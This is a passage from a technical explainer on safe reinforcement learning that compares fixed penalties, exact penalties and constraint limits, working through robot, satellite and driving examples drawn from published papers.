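where τ is the agent's time horizon, related to the discount factor by γ = e^(−1/τ). Take a robot that needs five seconds to cross the shelf and has a horizon of one second. The threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, 295 if it lasts five and about 44,000 if it lasts ten. With a one-second fall, the threshold drops from 59 to 4.4 as the horizon lengthens from 0.2 seconds to 1, then creeps up to 5.4 at ten seconds, because a patient robot gives more weight to the unpleasant drive across the shelf.

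The practical advice is to penalise the earliest event that makes failure certain, which Massiani and colleagues connect with the engineering maxim "fail fast". Suppose γ = 0.99 and a falling robot takes 500 steps to hit the floor. If the designer penalises the impact, the penalty must be about 15,100. If the designer can detect within ten steps that the robot has left the shelf and penalises that instead, 11 is enough. However, penalising states from which the robot could still recover rules out some policies, and the best safe policy may be among them.

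### How the ordinary reward changes the threshold

The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from the planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided its position and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 states and calculated the optimal policy for several rewards, with a discount factor of 0.6.

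In the first version, the satellite earns a point only when it is motionless at the target altitude. Any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that can no longer avoid failure cannot earn any reward. In the second, it earns a point whenever it is near the target altitude, at any speed. The threshold rises to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to stop still earns reward as it passes the target. The third version subtracts a point for high speed and a further amount for thruster use. This raises the threshold to 136, because failing early would avoid the losses that some safe states now carry.

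Massiani and colleagues conclude from this that extra reward for states inside the kernel, or extra punishment for states outside it, never raises the threshold, but extra reward outside the kernel or extra punishment inside it can. Designers often add such rewards and punishments to give the agent more frequent feedback, without knowing where the kernel ends, so they may make a previously adequate penalty too small.

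### Random failures and the Minmax penalty

The theorem assumes a deterministic world, but a similar result holds for finite tasks with random transitions. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) restates this result. If some policy stays within a set of safe states with probability 1, then a modified reward exists whose best policy is both safe and optimal for the original reward. A robot that slips at random can still meet this condition by keeping far enough from the edge.

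The result does not extend to every strict requirement. Zeitler and colleagues show that there may be no optimal policy when the agent must eventually reach a certain state, or must keep returning to it forever. Suppose a robot must visit a charging station at some point, and the visit reduces its reward. With discounting, the robot always does slightly better by postponing the visit another step, but it may not postpone the visit forever. There is therefore no best policy for a penalty to make compliant.

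If every policy carries some risk of failure, no penalty, however large, can produce a safe one. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which studies language models trained under worst-case constraints, considers a penalty that grows without bound. If the best policy's return stays finite, that policy must avoid the penalised region with probability 1. If no policy can comply, every return falls to minus infinity. The paper suggests checking in advance that compliance is possible by setting the limit at a level that an existing policy has already met. That check is less reliable in a random environment, where runs that happened to stay within the limit don't prove that any policy always will.

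Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in this situation and recommend a limit on risk instead, which the next section examines. If the penalty were large enough, a robot with an unavoidable one-in-a-million chance of falling on each step would give up almost any reward to take fewer steps.

A different response is to ask for the lowest achievable probability of failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards are. Two properties of the environment determine how large it can be. The diameter D is the longest time, in expected steps, that a policy can take to end an episode. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of failure: it is the smallest difference in failure probability between policies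 that differ at all. (Only deterministic policies count, since an agent that randomises could make the difference as small as it liked.)

Suppose that zero lies somewhere in the range of task rewards. Changing policy can then gain the agent at most (r_max − r_min)D over an episode. If the new policy is riskier, it fails more often by at least K, and so loses at least pK in penalties. The extra risk cannot pay if

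p > (r_max − r_min)D/K

With a reward range of 1 and episodes of up to 50 steps, the bound depends on how much the agent's choices change its chance of failure. In a deterministic world, a policy's chance of failure is either 0 or 1, so K is 1 and the bound is 50. If the agent's choices change that chance by as little as 10 percentage points, the bound is 500.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first presented this formula as the exact threshold. In the 2024 version, they replaced that claim with a lower and an upper bound and proved that accurately estimating the true Minmax penalty is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The revision makes sense because the formula combines two worst cases, the longest episodes and the smallest differences in risk. These may occur in different parts of an environment, and the formula can then give a larger penalty than any real policy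 requires.

The practical algorithm sets the penalty without calculating D and K. In the latest version, described in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. The penalty therefore changes during training, but the designer has no new setting to tune.

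The rule has a feedback effect if the estimates include past penalties, as they would when the agent learns from the modified reward. Suppose the highest value is 10, and in its most dangerous state the agent fails with probability q and otherwise earns nothing. The lowest value is then −qp, and the rule gives p = 10 + qp, or p = 10/(1 − q). The penalty settles at 20 if q is 0.5 and at 100 if q is 0.9, so it rises with the danger, as the theory requires. But if some state leads to certain failure on the next step, no finite p satisfies the equation, and the penalty would keep growing as long as the agent kept updating that state.

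Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where an agent starts beside a pool of lava and must reach a goal. On each step the agent may slip and take a random action instead of the one it chose. Without slipping, a relatively small learned penalty was enough to minimise failures. As slipping became more likely, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still became more common, because the agent can slip into the lava before it gets away from the starting position.

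Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained agents with a range of fixed penalties on a simpler task, a walk along a chain of states, and found that penalties that were too large could lengthen training. In the lava gridworld, the learned penalty balanced the failure rate well against the time needed to learn. On simulated robots, the method led to fewer failures than constrained algorithms. Its theory covers only failures that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, so a broken vase counts as much as an injured child.

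### From optimal policies to trained ones

To calculate a sufficient penalty, the designer has to know the longest time an unavoidable failure can take, but the dynamics are often unknown, and there may be no longest time. A pencil balanced on its tip falls quickly if it starts with a visible tilt, but the closer to upright it starts, the longer it takes, without limit. The same is true of many standard models of physical systems, in which small changes in state have only small immediate effects. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their continuous-time theorem does not cover such models, but argue that the unlimited delays are usually an artefact of the model, since real pencils fall in a reasonable time. The satellite example had a longest time only because its state space was divided into a grid with a finite number of states.

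Thomas and colleagues have the agent learn a model of the dynamics and use it to look ahead. Their guarantee still holds when the model is imperfect, as long as the model predicts a set of possible outcomes for each action and that set always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst outcome in its set. If at least one action is still worth as much as earning r_min forever, the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar states, the sets may have to be so wide that no action meets this condition.

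The implemented algorithm departs from this theory. Its model is a small group of neural networks, and nothing ensures that the true outcome lies among their predictions. It averages the predictions instead of taking the worst, because using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. It sets H to 10, which worked slightly better than 5, although the true delay for robots such as the simulated humanoid is unknown. It also recalculates C from the formula as it observes higher and lower rewards, so the penalty is not strictly constant. On four simulated robots, the algorithm achieved returns comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. This supports the formula as a guide to the size of the penalty, but fewer violations during training is a much weaker result than a policy that never fails.

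#### Neural networks and large penalties

The theorem relies on the agent assigning each state its own value, so that a penalty can lower values outside the kernel without affecting those inside. A neural network instead generalises between similar states, and states on either side of the kernel's edge may look almost identical. A huge penalty outside the kernel can therefore make safe states inside it look dangerous, and good outcomes inside can hide the danger outside. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a policy represented by a network.

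*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) warns that very large penalties can also make training numerically unstable, so picking a number that is certainly larger than necessary may not work well. Some researchers respond with a curriculum, in which training proceeds through stages of increasing difficulty. Massiani and colleagues suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough, but finding it requires some of the search that the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

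Safety and performance can also conflict during training, even when the optimal policy reconciles them. *FAITH* (2026) observes that a penalty combines both in one policy update, so an improvement in safety can undo progress on the task when the two require opposite changes. Adaptive methods have the same problem. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), existing methods for constrained learning tend either to violate strict safety requirements or to meet them with extremely low task performance. The ants that learned nothing at a penalty weight of 5 are an example of the latter. But a large penalty sometimes works as the theory predicts, as it did for Yun and colleagues' vehicle, which stayed in its lane in every test episode under a high penalty.

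#### Entropy bonuses

Many popular training algorithms, such as the well-known soft actor-critic (SAC), reward the agent for behaving unpredictably, mainly to encourage exploration. This bonus breaks the guarantee even if training is perfect. It equals a constant α, called the temperature, times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions.

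Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty can rule out failure completely once the objective includes an entropy bonus. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the value of the action and α is the weight on the bonus. This probability is never zero, so the agent always has some chance of taking an action that leads to failure. A large enough penalty can only push the probability of each such action below a chosen level δ.

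The penalty must grow with the temperature α. Suppose an agent has one safe action and one unsafe action, and the penalty makes the unsafe one worse by 20 points. If we ignore the temperature's effect on the values themselves, the agent takes the unsafe action about twice in a billion choices at α = 1, 1.8% of the time at α = 5, and 27% of the time at α = 20. Keeping unsafe choices below 1% requires a gap of at least 4.6α between the two actions' values. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld with a cliff, where a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. The need for a larger penalty is easy to miss when the algorithm adjusts α automatically, as Thomas and colleagues' SAC-based method does. Their formula for C does not include the entropy bonus.

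A partial remedy is to train with the bonus and then deploy the agent so that it always takes its most probable action. Massiani and colleagues prove that this policy is safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value, which restores much of the original result. The bonus also helps because an agent that gains from having many acceptable actions tends to avoid places where most actions are dangerous. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained at higher temperatures coped better with random disturbances to their actions.

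The hopper trained with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling. As the temperature rose, it learned one of two robust behaviours, either hopping forward more slowly or standing still and collecting the reward for staying upright.

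## Can a fixed penalty keep risk at a set level above zero?

An ordinary fixed penalty often cannot hold risk at a set level above zero, even when the designer knows the ideal weight. If some risk is acceptable, the best policy may have to choose at random between a safer and a riskier course of action, and no weight makes the right mixture the agent's single best choice. A constant weight can work if it applies only to expected cost above the limit, but the training algorithm must then estimate expected cost separately from reward.

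### All or nothing around the threshold

Suppose the designer of the two-route robot accepts a collision on up to 5% of trips, and the robot may now pick its route at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability θ, its expected return is 8 + 2θ and its expected number of collisions per trip is 0.1θ. To stay within the limit, θ can be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time and has an expected return of 9, one point more than always taking the safe route.

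Under a fixed penalty, the robot instead maximises

8 + 2θ − 0.1λθ = 8 + θ(2 − 0.1λ)

This is a straight line in θ, so even when the robot can randomise, it still always takes the shortcut if λ is below 20 and never takes it if λ is above 20. At exactly 20 the line is flat, and every mixture is worth 8, including those that break the limit.

Massiani and colleagues give a smaller example with the same outcome. An agent can stay where it is, which earns nothing, or step into failure, which earns a reward. After discounting, failure adds 0.1 to the return and 0.1 to the risk, and the limit on risk is 0.01. Treated as a single choice, the best policy within that limit is to fail with probability θ = 0.1. With a penalty p, the objective becomes 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p), so the agent always fails when p is below 10 and never fails when it is above 10. At p = 10, the objective is zero for every θ. Massiani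 and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

### Why the best policy may need to randomise

Without a constraint, an agent never needs to randomise. The value of a mixture of policies is an average of their individual values, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Under a limit on risk, the agent may need to randomise, because a policy that is too risky on its own may be acceptable as part of a mixture.

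In a task with finitely many states and actions, each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph of expected return against expected cost. The points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies and whose upper boundary is the trade-off curve. Training with a fixed weight λ finds the point furthest in a direction set by λ. That point is a corner unless λ equals the slope of an edge, in which case all points on that edge tie. A cost limit usually falls partway along an edge, so the policy the designer wants is a mixture of the policies at the edge's two ends. With a limit of zero, however, the task reduces to an ordinary unconstrained one among the states from which the agent can avoid failure.

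A fixed weight does better where the trade-off curve bends smoothly. Suppose the robot can also choose how fast to drive the shortcut, and the best return at a collision rate of q is 8 + 40q − 200q², for q up to 0.1. With λ = 20, the robot's single best choice is q = 0.05, exactly the limit. The designer still has to find this weight, but a small error in it changes the collision rate only slightly, to 0.04 with λ = 24 or 0.06 with λ = 16.

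An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable behaviour, smooths the robot's response to the penalty weight in a similar way. At a temperature of 1, the original two-route robot would take the shortcut half the time at λ = 20 and about 20% of the time at λ = 34. Each weight then gives one mixture of the two routes, but the weight needed for a set level of risk also depends on the temperature.

### What a zero duality gap proves

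A well-known theorem seems to contradict the two-route example. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. They call the constrained problem and the fixed-weight problem equivalent, in the sense that both trace out the same trade-off curve.

The theorem concerns the Lagrangian, J_r − λ(J_c − d). For any λ, its highest value over all policies is at least the best feasible return, because J_c − d is zero or negative for a feasible policy. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible return, and λ* gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest bound and the best feasible return.

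For the two-route robot with a limit of 0.05, the shortcut gives a Lagrangian of 10 − 0.05λ and the safe route gives 8 + 0.05λ. The larger of the two is lowest at λ* = 20, where both equal 9. The half-and-half policy also earns 9, so the duality gap is zero.

The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The set of possible occupancy measures is convex, meaning that for any two policies and any mixing proportion, some third policy has frequencies that mix theirs in that proportion. Its return and cost then mix theirs in the same proportion. The trade-off curve over all randomised policies therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave. This concavity makes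 the duality gap zero, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

The theorem equates two values, but neither determines a policy. A designer can know that λ* is 20 and that the best return is 9 without knowing how often the robot should take the shortcut. If the designer trains the robot with λ = 20, it may learn to take the shortcut at any frequency, because all frequencies are optimal for that weight.

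Paternain and colleagues tested the theory in a gridworld where the shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer one crosses a safe bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with a probability of 99%. When the researchers calculated the best policy exactly for each weight, the duality gap was effectively zero, and the agent learned to use the safe bridge. However, the experiment provides little evidence about recovering a mixture, because always taking the safe bridge is feasible and nearly optimal under such a strict limit. The two-route robot, by contrast, would have lost one point out of nine by always taking the safe route.

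### From the right weight to the right policy

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, examines this difficulty using the example of a robot that monitors two rooms joined by a corridor. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much time as possible in the corridor. From the corridor it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to the corridor. The best policy chooses between the two available moves in each place with equal probability, which divides the robot's time equally among the three places.

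A designer who uses fixed weights would give the robot 1 point for each step in the corridor and λ₁ or λ₂ points for each step in a room. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the corridor as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the rooms. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot enters the room with that weight and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal.

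Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions of the constrained problem are always among the policies that are optimal at the penalty weight λ*. If only one policy is optimal at λ*, training with that weight finds the solution. If several are optimal, the designer still has to work out which one solves the constrained problem, and in the monitoring example this is as hard as the original problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because constrained problems often require randomised policies, while an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution as well.

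Their remedy, called state augmentation, gives the policy the current weights as an extra input. During training, the agent tries many weights and learns the best response to each. Once deployed, it keeps adjusting the weights according to its record. For the two-route robot, the weight would rise while the robot collided on more than 5% of trips and fall while it collided on fewer. The robot would take the shortcut when the weight was below 20 and the safe route when it was above 20.

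The policy in use at any moment then doesn't meet the requirements on its own, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average behaviour meets them with probability 1. They also prove that its return is within a small margin of the optimum, proportional to the size of the weight adjustments. In the monitoring example, the robot switched between always staying in a room and always leaving it. None of the ten-step stretches they plotted met the target of one third, but the average over all of them did. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

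The weight in this method works as a memory of past violations, and other methods give the agent such a memory more directly. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of constraint use to the state and adjusts each reward by the change in a penalty on that record. The adjustment stays bounded, whereas an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues made the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeded its budget. With a memory, the two-route robot could alternate between the routes instead of tossing a coin.

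Another solution is to save the policies an adaptive method produces during training and draw one at random for each run, which again gives the correct average behaviour. However, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not average their behaviour, so the designer would have to store all the networks.

### When no weight makes the right policy optimal

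In the examples so far, the right policy was among the optimal ones at λ*, but in some problems it is not optimal at any weight. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from ordinary optimisation. The goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x no higher than a limit ε. As x rises, cos x falls and sin x grows, so the solution is the largest x the limit allows. With ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

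With a penalty weight c, the problem is to minimise cos x + c sin x. This function is concave (it arches upwards), so its minimum is at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit because sin x is 1 there. When c is above 1, the minimum moves to 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its largest. At c = 1, both ends give a value of 1, while the constrained solution gives about 1.37. The Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution is about 0.58, and using it as the weight puts the minimum at π/2 again.

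Here the duality gap is not zero, because the best lower bound that any weight gives is 0.5 and the true minimum is 0.87. Randomising would close the gap. If x could be 0 half the time and π/2 the other half, sin x and cos x would both average exactly 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues' problem allows only a single x, so no fixed weight yields its solution.

Reinforcement learning usually allows such mixtures, so this second kind of failure arises only when something restricts the policy. Suppose the robot must commit to one route, and a new middle route has a return of 8.5 and a collision on 5% of trips. With a limit of 5%, the middle route is the best choice. Under a fixed penalty it is worth 8.5 − 0.05λ, which beats the safe route only if λ is below 10 and beats the shortcut only if λ is above 30. No weight satisfies both conditions. If the robot could randomise, it would have no reason to take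 the middle route, because mixing the other two gives the same collision rate and a return of 9.

Neural networks can impose similar restrictions. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap remains small if a network can closely imitate every possible policy, but their bound grows with both the multiplier and the time horizon. Suppose rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99, the relevant multiplier is 20, and the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the ideal ones by a total of 0.01. The bound then allows a loss of 21 points out of a highest possible return of 100. In the gridworld, the gap widened as the researchers forced the policy to treat larger groups of neighbouring squares alike.

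They also acknowledge that most networks used in practice do not meet the condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If the two-route robot had to steer left for one route and right for the other, a single bell curve could not represent an even choice between them. A curve centred between the two would often send the robot straight ahead.

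Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive gap for agents that must do well under the worst plausible dynamics. The gap disappears when the dynamics are known. Different policies can have different worst cases, so the worst-case return of a mixture of policies may not be the average of their worst-case returns.

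### Penalising only the excess

A designer can keep a constant weight and still solve the two-route problem by changing what the weight multiplies. An exact penalty applies only to the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit:

J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d)

This weight is written as κ to distinguish it from λ. The objective now includes the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the penalty is zero until θ reaches 0.5, so the robot's objective rises with θ up to that point. Beyond it, each unit increase in θ adds 2 points and incurs a penalty of 0.1κ. If κ is above 20, the objective falls from there on, and the half-and-half policy is the unique optimum. The solution is the same whether κ is 21 or 2,000.

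The general argument is short. If κ is at least λ*, then for every policy

J_r − κ · max(0, J_c − d) ≤ J_r − λ*(J_c − d) ≤ best feasible return

The second inequality follows from the zero duality gap. The best feasible policy incurs no penalty, so it reaches the upper bound. If κ is strictly greater than λ*, any policy that exceeds the risk limit scores below that bound.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) bases an algorithm called P3O on this result. Its theorem allows κ to equal the largest Lagrange multiplier, but κ needs to be strictly larger. For example, at κ = 20, the two-route robot scores 9 whether it follows the half-and-half policy or always takes the shortcut.

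Their proof also assumes that the constrained solution optimises the Lagrangian, which may not be true for a restricted policy. An exact penalty may still work in that case, but κ has to be larger. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, κ must exceed about 1.73, three times the multiplier. For the robot that must commit to one of three routes, any κ above 30 makes the middle route the best choice, which no ordinary penalty weight can do.

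#### Why a quadratic penalty falls short

A squared penalty again leaves a small violation at any finite weight. With a penalty of β times the squared excess, the two-route robot collides on 6% of trips at β = 1,000 and on 5.1% at β = 10,000.

This can be acceptable in exchange for a smooth objective, which is easier to optimise. Wolf and colleagues train exploring agents with a quadratic penalty and guarantee that the final policy exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen tolerance. That guarantee covers a single policy that the designer can deploy, unlike guarantees about an average over training. A designer could also aim for a slightly stricter limit. With β = 1,000, for example, a target of 4% would give the two-route robot a collision rate of 5%.

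#### Why the penalty cannot go into each step's reward

The order of averaging and subtracting matters. Suppose the designer tries to build the exact penalty into the reward by penalizing each trip by κ times its excess over 0.05. The excess is 0.95 on a trip with a collision and zero otherwise. The expected penalty for the shortcut is then 0.095κ, so the objective is again linear in θ. The robot always takes the shortcut if κ is below about 21 and never takes it if κ is higher.

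The algorithm must therefore estimate the average cost over many trips before subtracting the limit. No reward for a single trip can do this, because whether a collision should be penalised depends on how often the robot collides on its other trips. In effect, the exact penalty applies a constant weight of κ while the estimated cost is above the limit and a weight of zero while it is below. This makes it somewhat less convenient for the designer than an ordinary fixed penalty.

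The estimate is also noisy. If the robot's true collision rate is 5%, a batch of 100 trips will typically show a rate between about 3% and 7%, so the penalty will switch on in some batches when the policy is within the limit and stay off in others when the policy exceeds it. A larger κ makes each of these mistakes more harmful.

Deployment can also move risk away from the set level. If the deployed agent always takes its most probable action, a robot that learned to take the shortcut 50.1% of the time will take it on every trip, and its collision rate will roughly double.

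### How sensitive exact penalties are to κ

P3O adds the exact penalty to PPO. It estimates how each update would change expected cost, adds the current excess over the limit, and penalises the total if it is positive. These estimates use the states that the old policy visited, not those the new policy will visit. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting worst-case error is proportional to κ and the number of constraints, and increases with the size of the policy change. In theory κ must exceed an unknown multiplier, but a very large κ makes updates less accurate in practice.

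Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to choose κ. The algorithm can start with a small κ and multiply it by a constant factor during each round of updates, up to a maximum. Alternatively, the designer can rescale the estimated advantages of actions, for both reward and cost, so that they have roughly the same spread on every task. This removes much of the dependence on units that makes ordinary penalty weights hard to transfer between tasks. With rescaling, a fixed κ gave good results across tasks, and the paper's default is 20. Zhang and colleagues report that training was "stable in a wide range of κ".

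One test of P3O used a version of Ant-Circle, the task on which an ordinary fixed weight was too small at 1 and too large at 5. With a cost limit of 50, P3O reached an average cost of 46 and a return of 254. An adaptive version of PPO stayed further below the limit, with a cost of 28, but had a lower return of 190. On a second task, where agents collect apples and avoid bombs, P3O's average cost was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5, so it came close to the limit but did not reliably stay below it.

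The warning in *CSPO* about large coefficients extends to P3O. In that paper's benchmark, P3O kept a simulated hopping robot just within a cost limit of 25, but its return was 1,255, compared with 1,692 for the paper's new method. The adaptive version of PPO had a return of 607.

A related method uses a smaller constant and adds a safeguard. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present USL, which applies an exact penalty to the predicted future cost of each action so that the limit holds in every state the agent visits, not just on average. They set κ to 5 on all six of their tasks and found this value effective, but they acknowledge that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate and may be infinite in critically dangerous states. USL therefore treats the network's action as a first guess and, if the predicted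 cost is still too high, adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps to reduce it.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar one-sided pattern for IP3O, another penalty method. The paper tests different values of a setting called α on two simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. With α at 0.1, agents earned more reward but often exceeded the limit. At 0.5, they met the limit and earned a reasonable reward. Higher values made little difference to safety.

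Augmented Lagrangian methods combine a quadratic penalty with a multiplier that changes during training. The multiplier removes the violation that a quadratic penalty alone would leave, so the penalty's coefficient can stay finite. The theory behind *PPO-EAL* (2026), one such method, requires this coefficient to be large enough, but the experiments use a small constant that mainly steadies the multiplier. The paper also tests coefficients up to 100 times larger on a simulated four-legged robot, and warns that large values may require retuning another setting.

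With an exact penalty, it is usually safer to set κ somewhat too high than too low. Below the threshold, the penalty is too weak to give the agent a reason to respect the limit. Above it, the optimal policy stays the same, but training gradually becomes noisier and less accurate as κ grows. With an ordinary penalty weight and a limit above zero, neither direction is safer in this way. The two-route robot, for example, gives up all the risk it was allowed as soon as λ passes 20.

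## Should a safety requirement be a cost to weigh or a limit to meet?

A limit suits a requirement that the agent must meet and that outsiders may want to check, while a penalty suits a harm that the designer would accept in return for enough benefit. Researchers disagree about which of these describes safety, and better algorithms would not settle the disagreement because it is about what the designer should ask for. Someone has to choose a number either way. A limit is easier to measure and audit than a weight, but it gives the agent no reason to reduce risk that is already below the limit.

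### The case for specifying safety separately

Ray and colleagues argue that designers should specify safety separately from the task. They start from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. They then use the reward to specify what the agent should do and constraints to specify what it should not do.

They expect this separation to help when an agent is given a new task. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. Their experiments do not test this conjecture. It also supports a separate cost signal more than it supports a limit, since a fixed-penalty method can reuse the same cost. The designer can't safely reuse the penalty weight, however. A limit carries over more easily, though not perfectly. If trips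 become twice as long, a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip becomes twice as strict per kilometre.

They argue for a limit in particular on the grounds that, below a certain level of cost, further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer, and the limit marks that level. This is plausible for the torque on a motor built to take a certain load, but much less so for collisions with people, where one collision in a hundred trips is clearly better than one in twenty.

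Ray and colleagues also respond to critics who say that constraints don't remove the design problem, because a badly designed cost function can be as dangerous as a badly designed reward. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs, although a learned cost can be wrong too.

### Relaxing a requirement without saying so

Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability. Suppose a company requires a language model to give no unsafe answers and trains it with a penalty for giving them. An engineer who lowers the penalty's weight may get a slightly more helpful model that gives a few unsafe answers. This relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. With a stated limit, the engineer would have to raise the limit, which is visibly a change to the requirement.

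A stated limit is also a claim about the finished model that other people can check and contest. If the model was trained with a penalty instead, an auditor can still measure how often it gives unsafe answers, but has no stated level to compare the result with.

The argument assumes that someone outside the project sees the limit. If the limit exists only in a configuration file, an engineer can change it as quietly as they could change a penalty weight. Conversely, a company that trains with a penalty could publish a target and report whether the model meets it.

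### The reward hypothesis

The opposing view draws on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who seems to need a limit has not yet found the right reward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues would rather improve the reward than add a separate cost signal and a new learning objective. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that the limits researchers typically use are loose enough to allow unacceptably frequent violations.

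Nangue Tasse and colleagues' own method weakens the first point. It applies a penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, so someone still has to specify which states are unsafe, and that list is effectively a cost function. The second point is a fair criticism of common practice, but a designer can set a stricter limit. In their experiments, the researchers set the limit for the competing constrained algorithms to zero because it worked best of the values they tried. Researchers can evidently tune a limit by trial and error, just as they tune a weight.

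The reward hypothesis is contested. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among three assumptions that have shaped the field. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that constrained problems differ from ordinary ones because the best policy may have to randomise, and no reward that merges the objective with the constraints singles out the right mixture. He concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" except in problems without such constraints.

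*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a single reward can express a designer's preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth about time. Under the fifth, putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that experience.

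Continuity, one of the two standard axioms that matter most here, requires that if a designer ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. A designer who satisfies this axiom must therefore have a break-even chance of collision, at which a fast but risky trip is as good as a slow, safe one. Someone who thinks that no saving of time could justify any risk of hitting a pedestrian violates the axiom.

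Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on expected cost can violate this, and the two-route robot is a simple example. With a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the designer prefers the safe route to the shortcut, which breaks the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with the safe route, the first mixture is just the safe route, with a return of 8. The second takes the shortcut on half of trips, which meets the limit exactly and has a return of 9. The designer now prefers the second mixture, which reverses the original preference.

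Whether this reversal is irrational depends on what the designer cares about. It looks odd if each trip matters on its own, since a risk that is unacceptable on one trip should be unacceptable on any similar trip, but it makes sense for a regulator who cares about the overall collision rate. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. They identify which goals a single reward can express, but leave open whether designers should have only such goals.

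### A penalty weight is an exchange rate

A designer who uses a single reward decides, intentionally or not, how much return should outweigh a given harm. Szepesvári describes Lagrange multipliers as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one, and any fixed weight works the same way. With λ = 30, one collision cancels out 30 points of return. The shortcut gains 2 points, so the robot should accept a collision risk of up to 6.7% to take it. The actual risk is 10%, so the robot should avoid the shortcut.

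Whether 30 is a sensible weight depends on what a point is worth. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring every term in money, so that the designer can add them up without inventing weights. Governments already price some of the relevant harms. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If the two-route robot earned one dollar per point and one collision in 10,000 were fatal, the risk of death alone would make each collision cost $1,160. The shortcut would then have to earn $116 more than the safe route to be worth taking, and a weight of 30 would be far too low.

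### What published driving rewards would accept

Knox and colleagues used the same reasoning to work out how much crash risk published reward functions for self-driving cars would allow. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three trips: one where the car stays parked, one where it reaches its destination, and one where it drives well until it crashes halfway.

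Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

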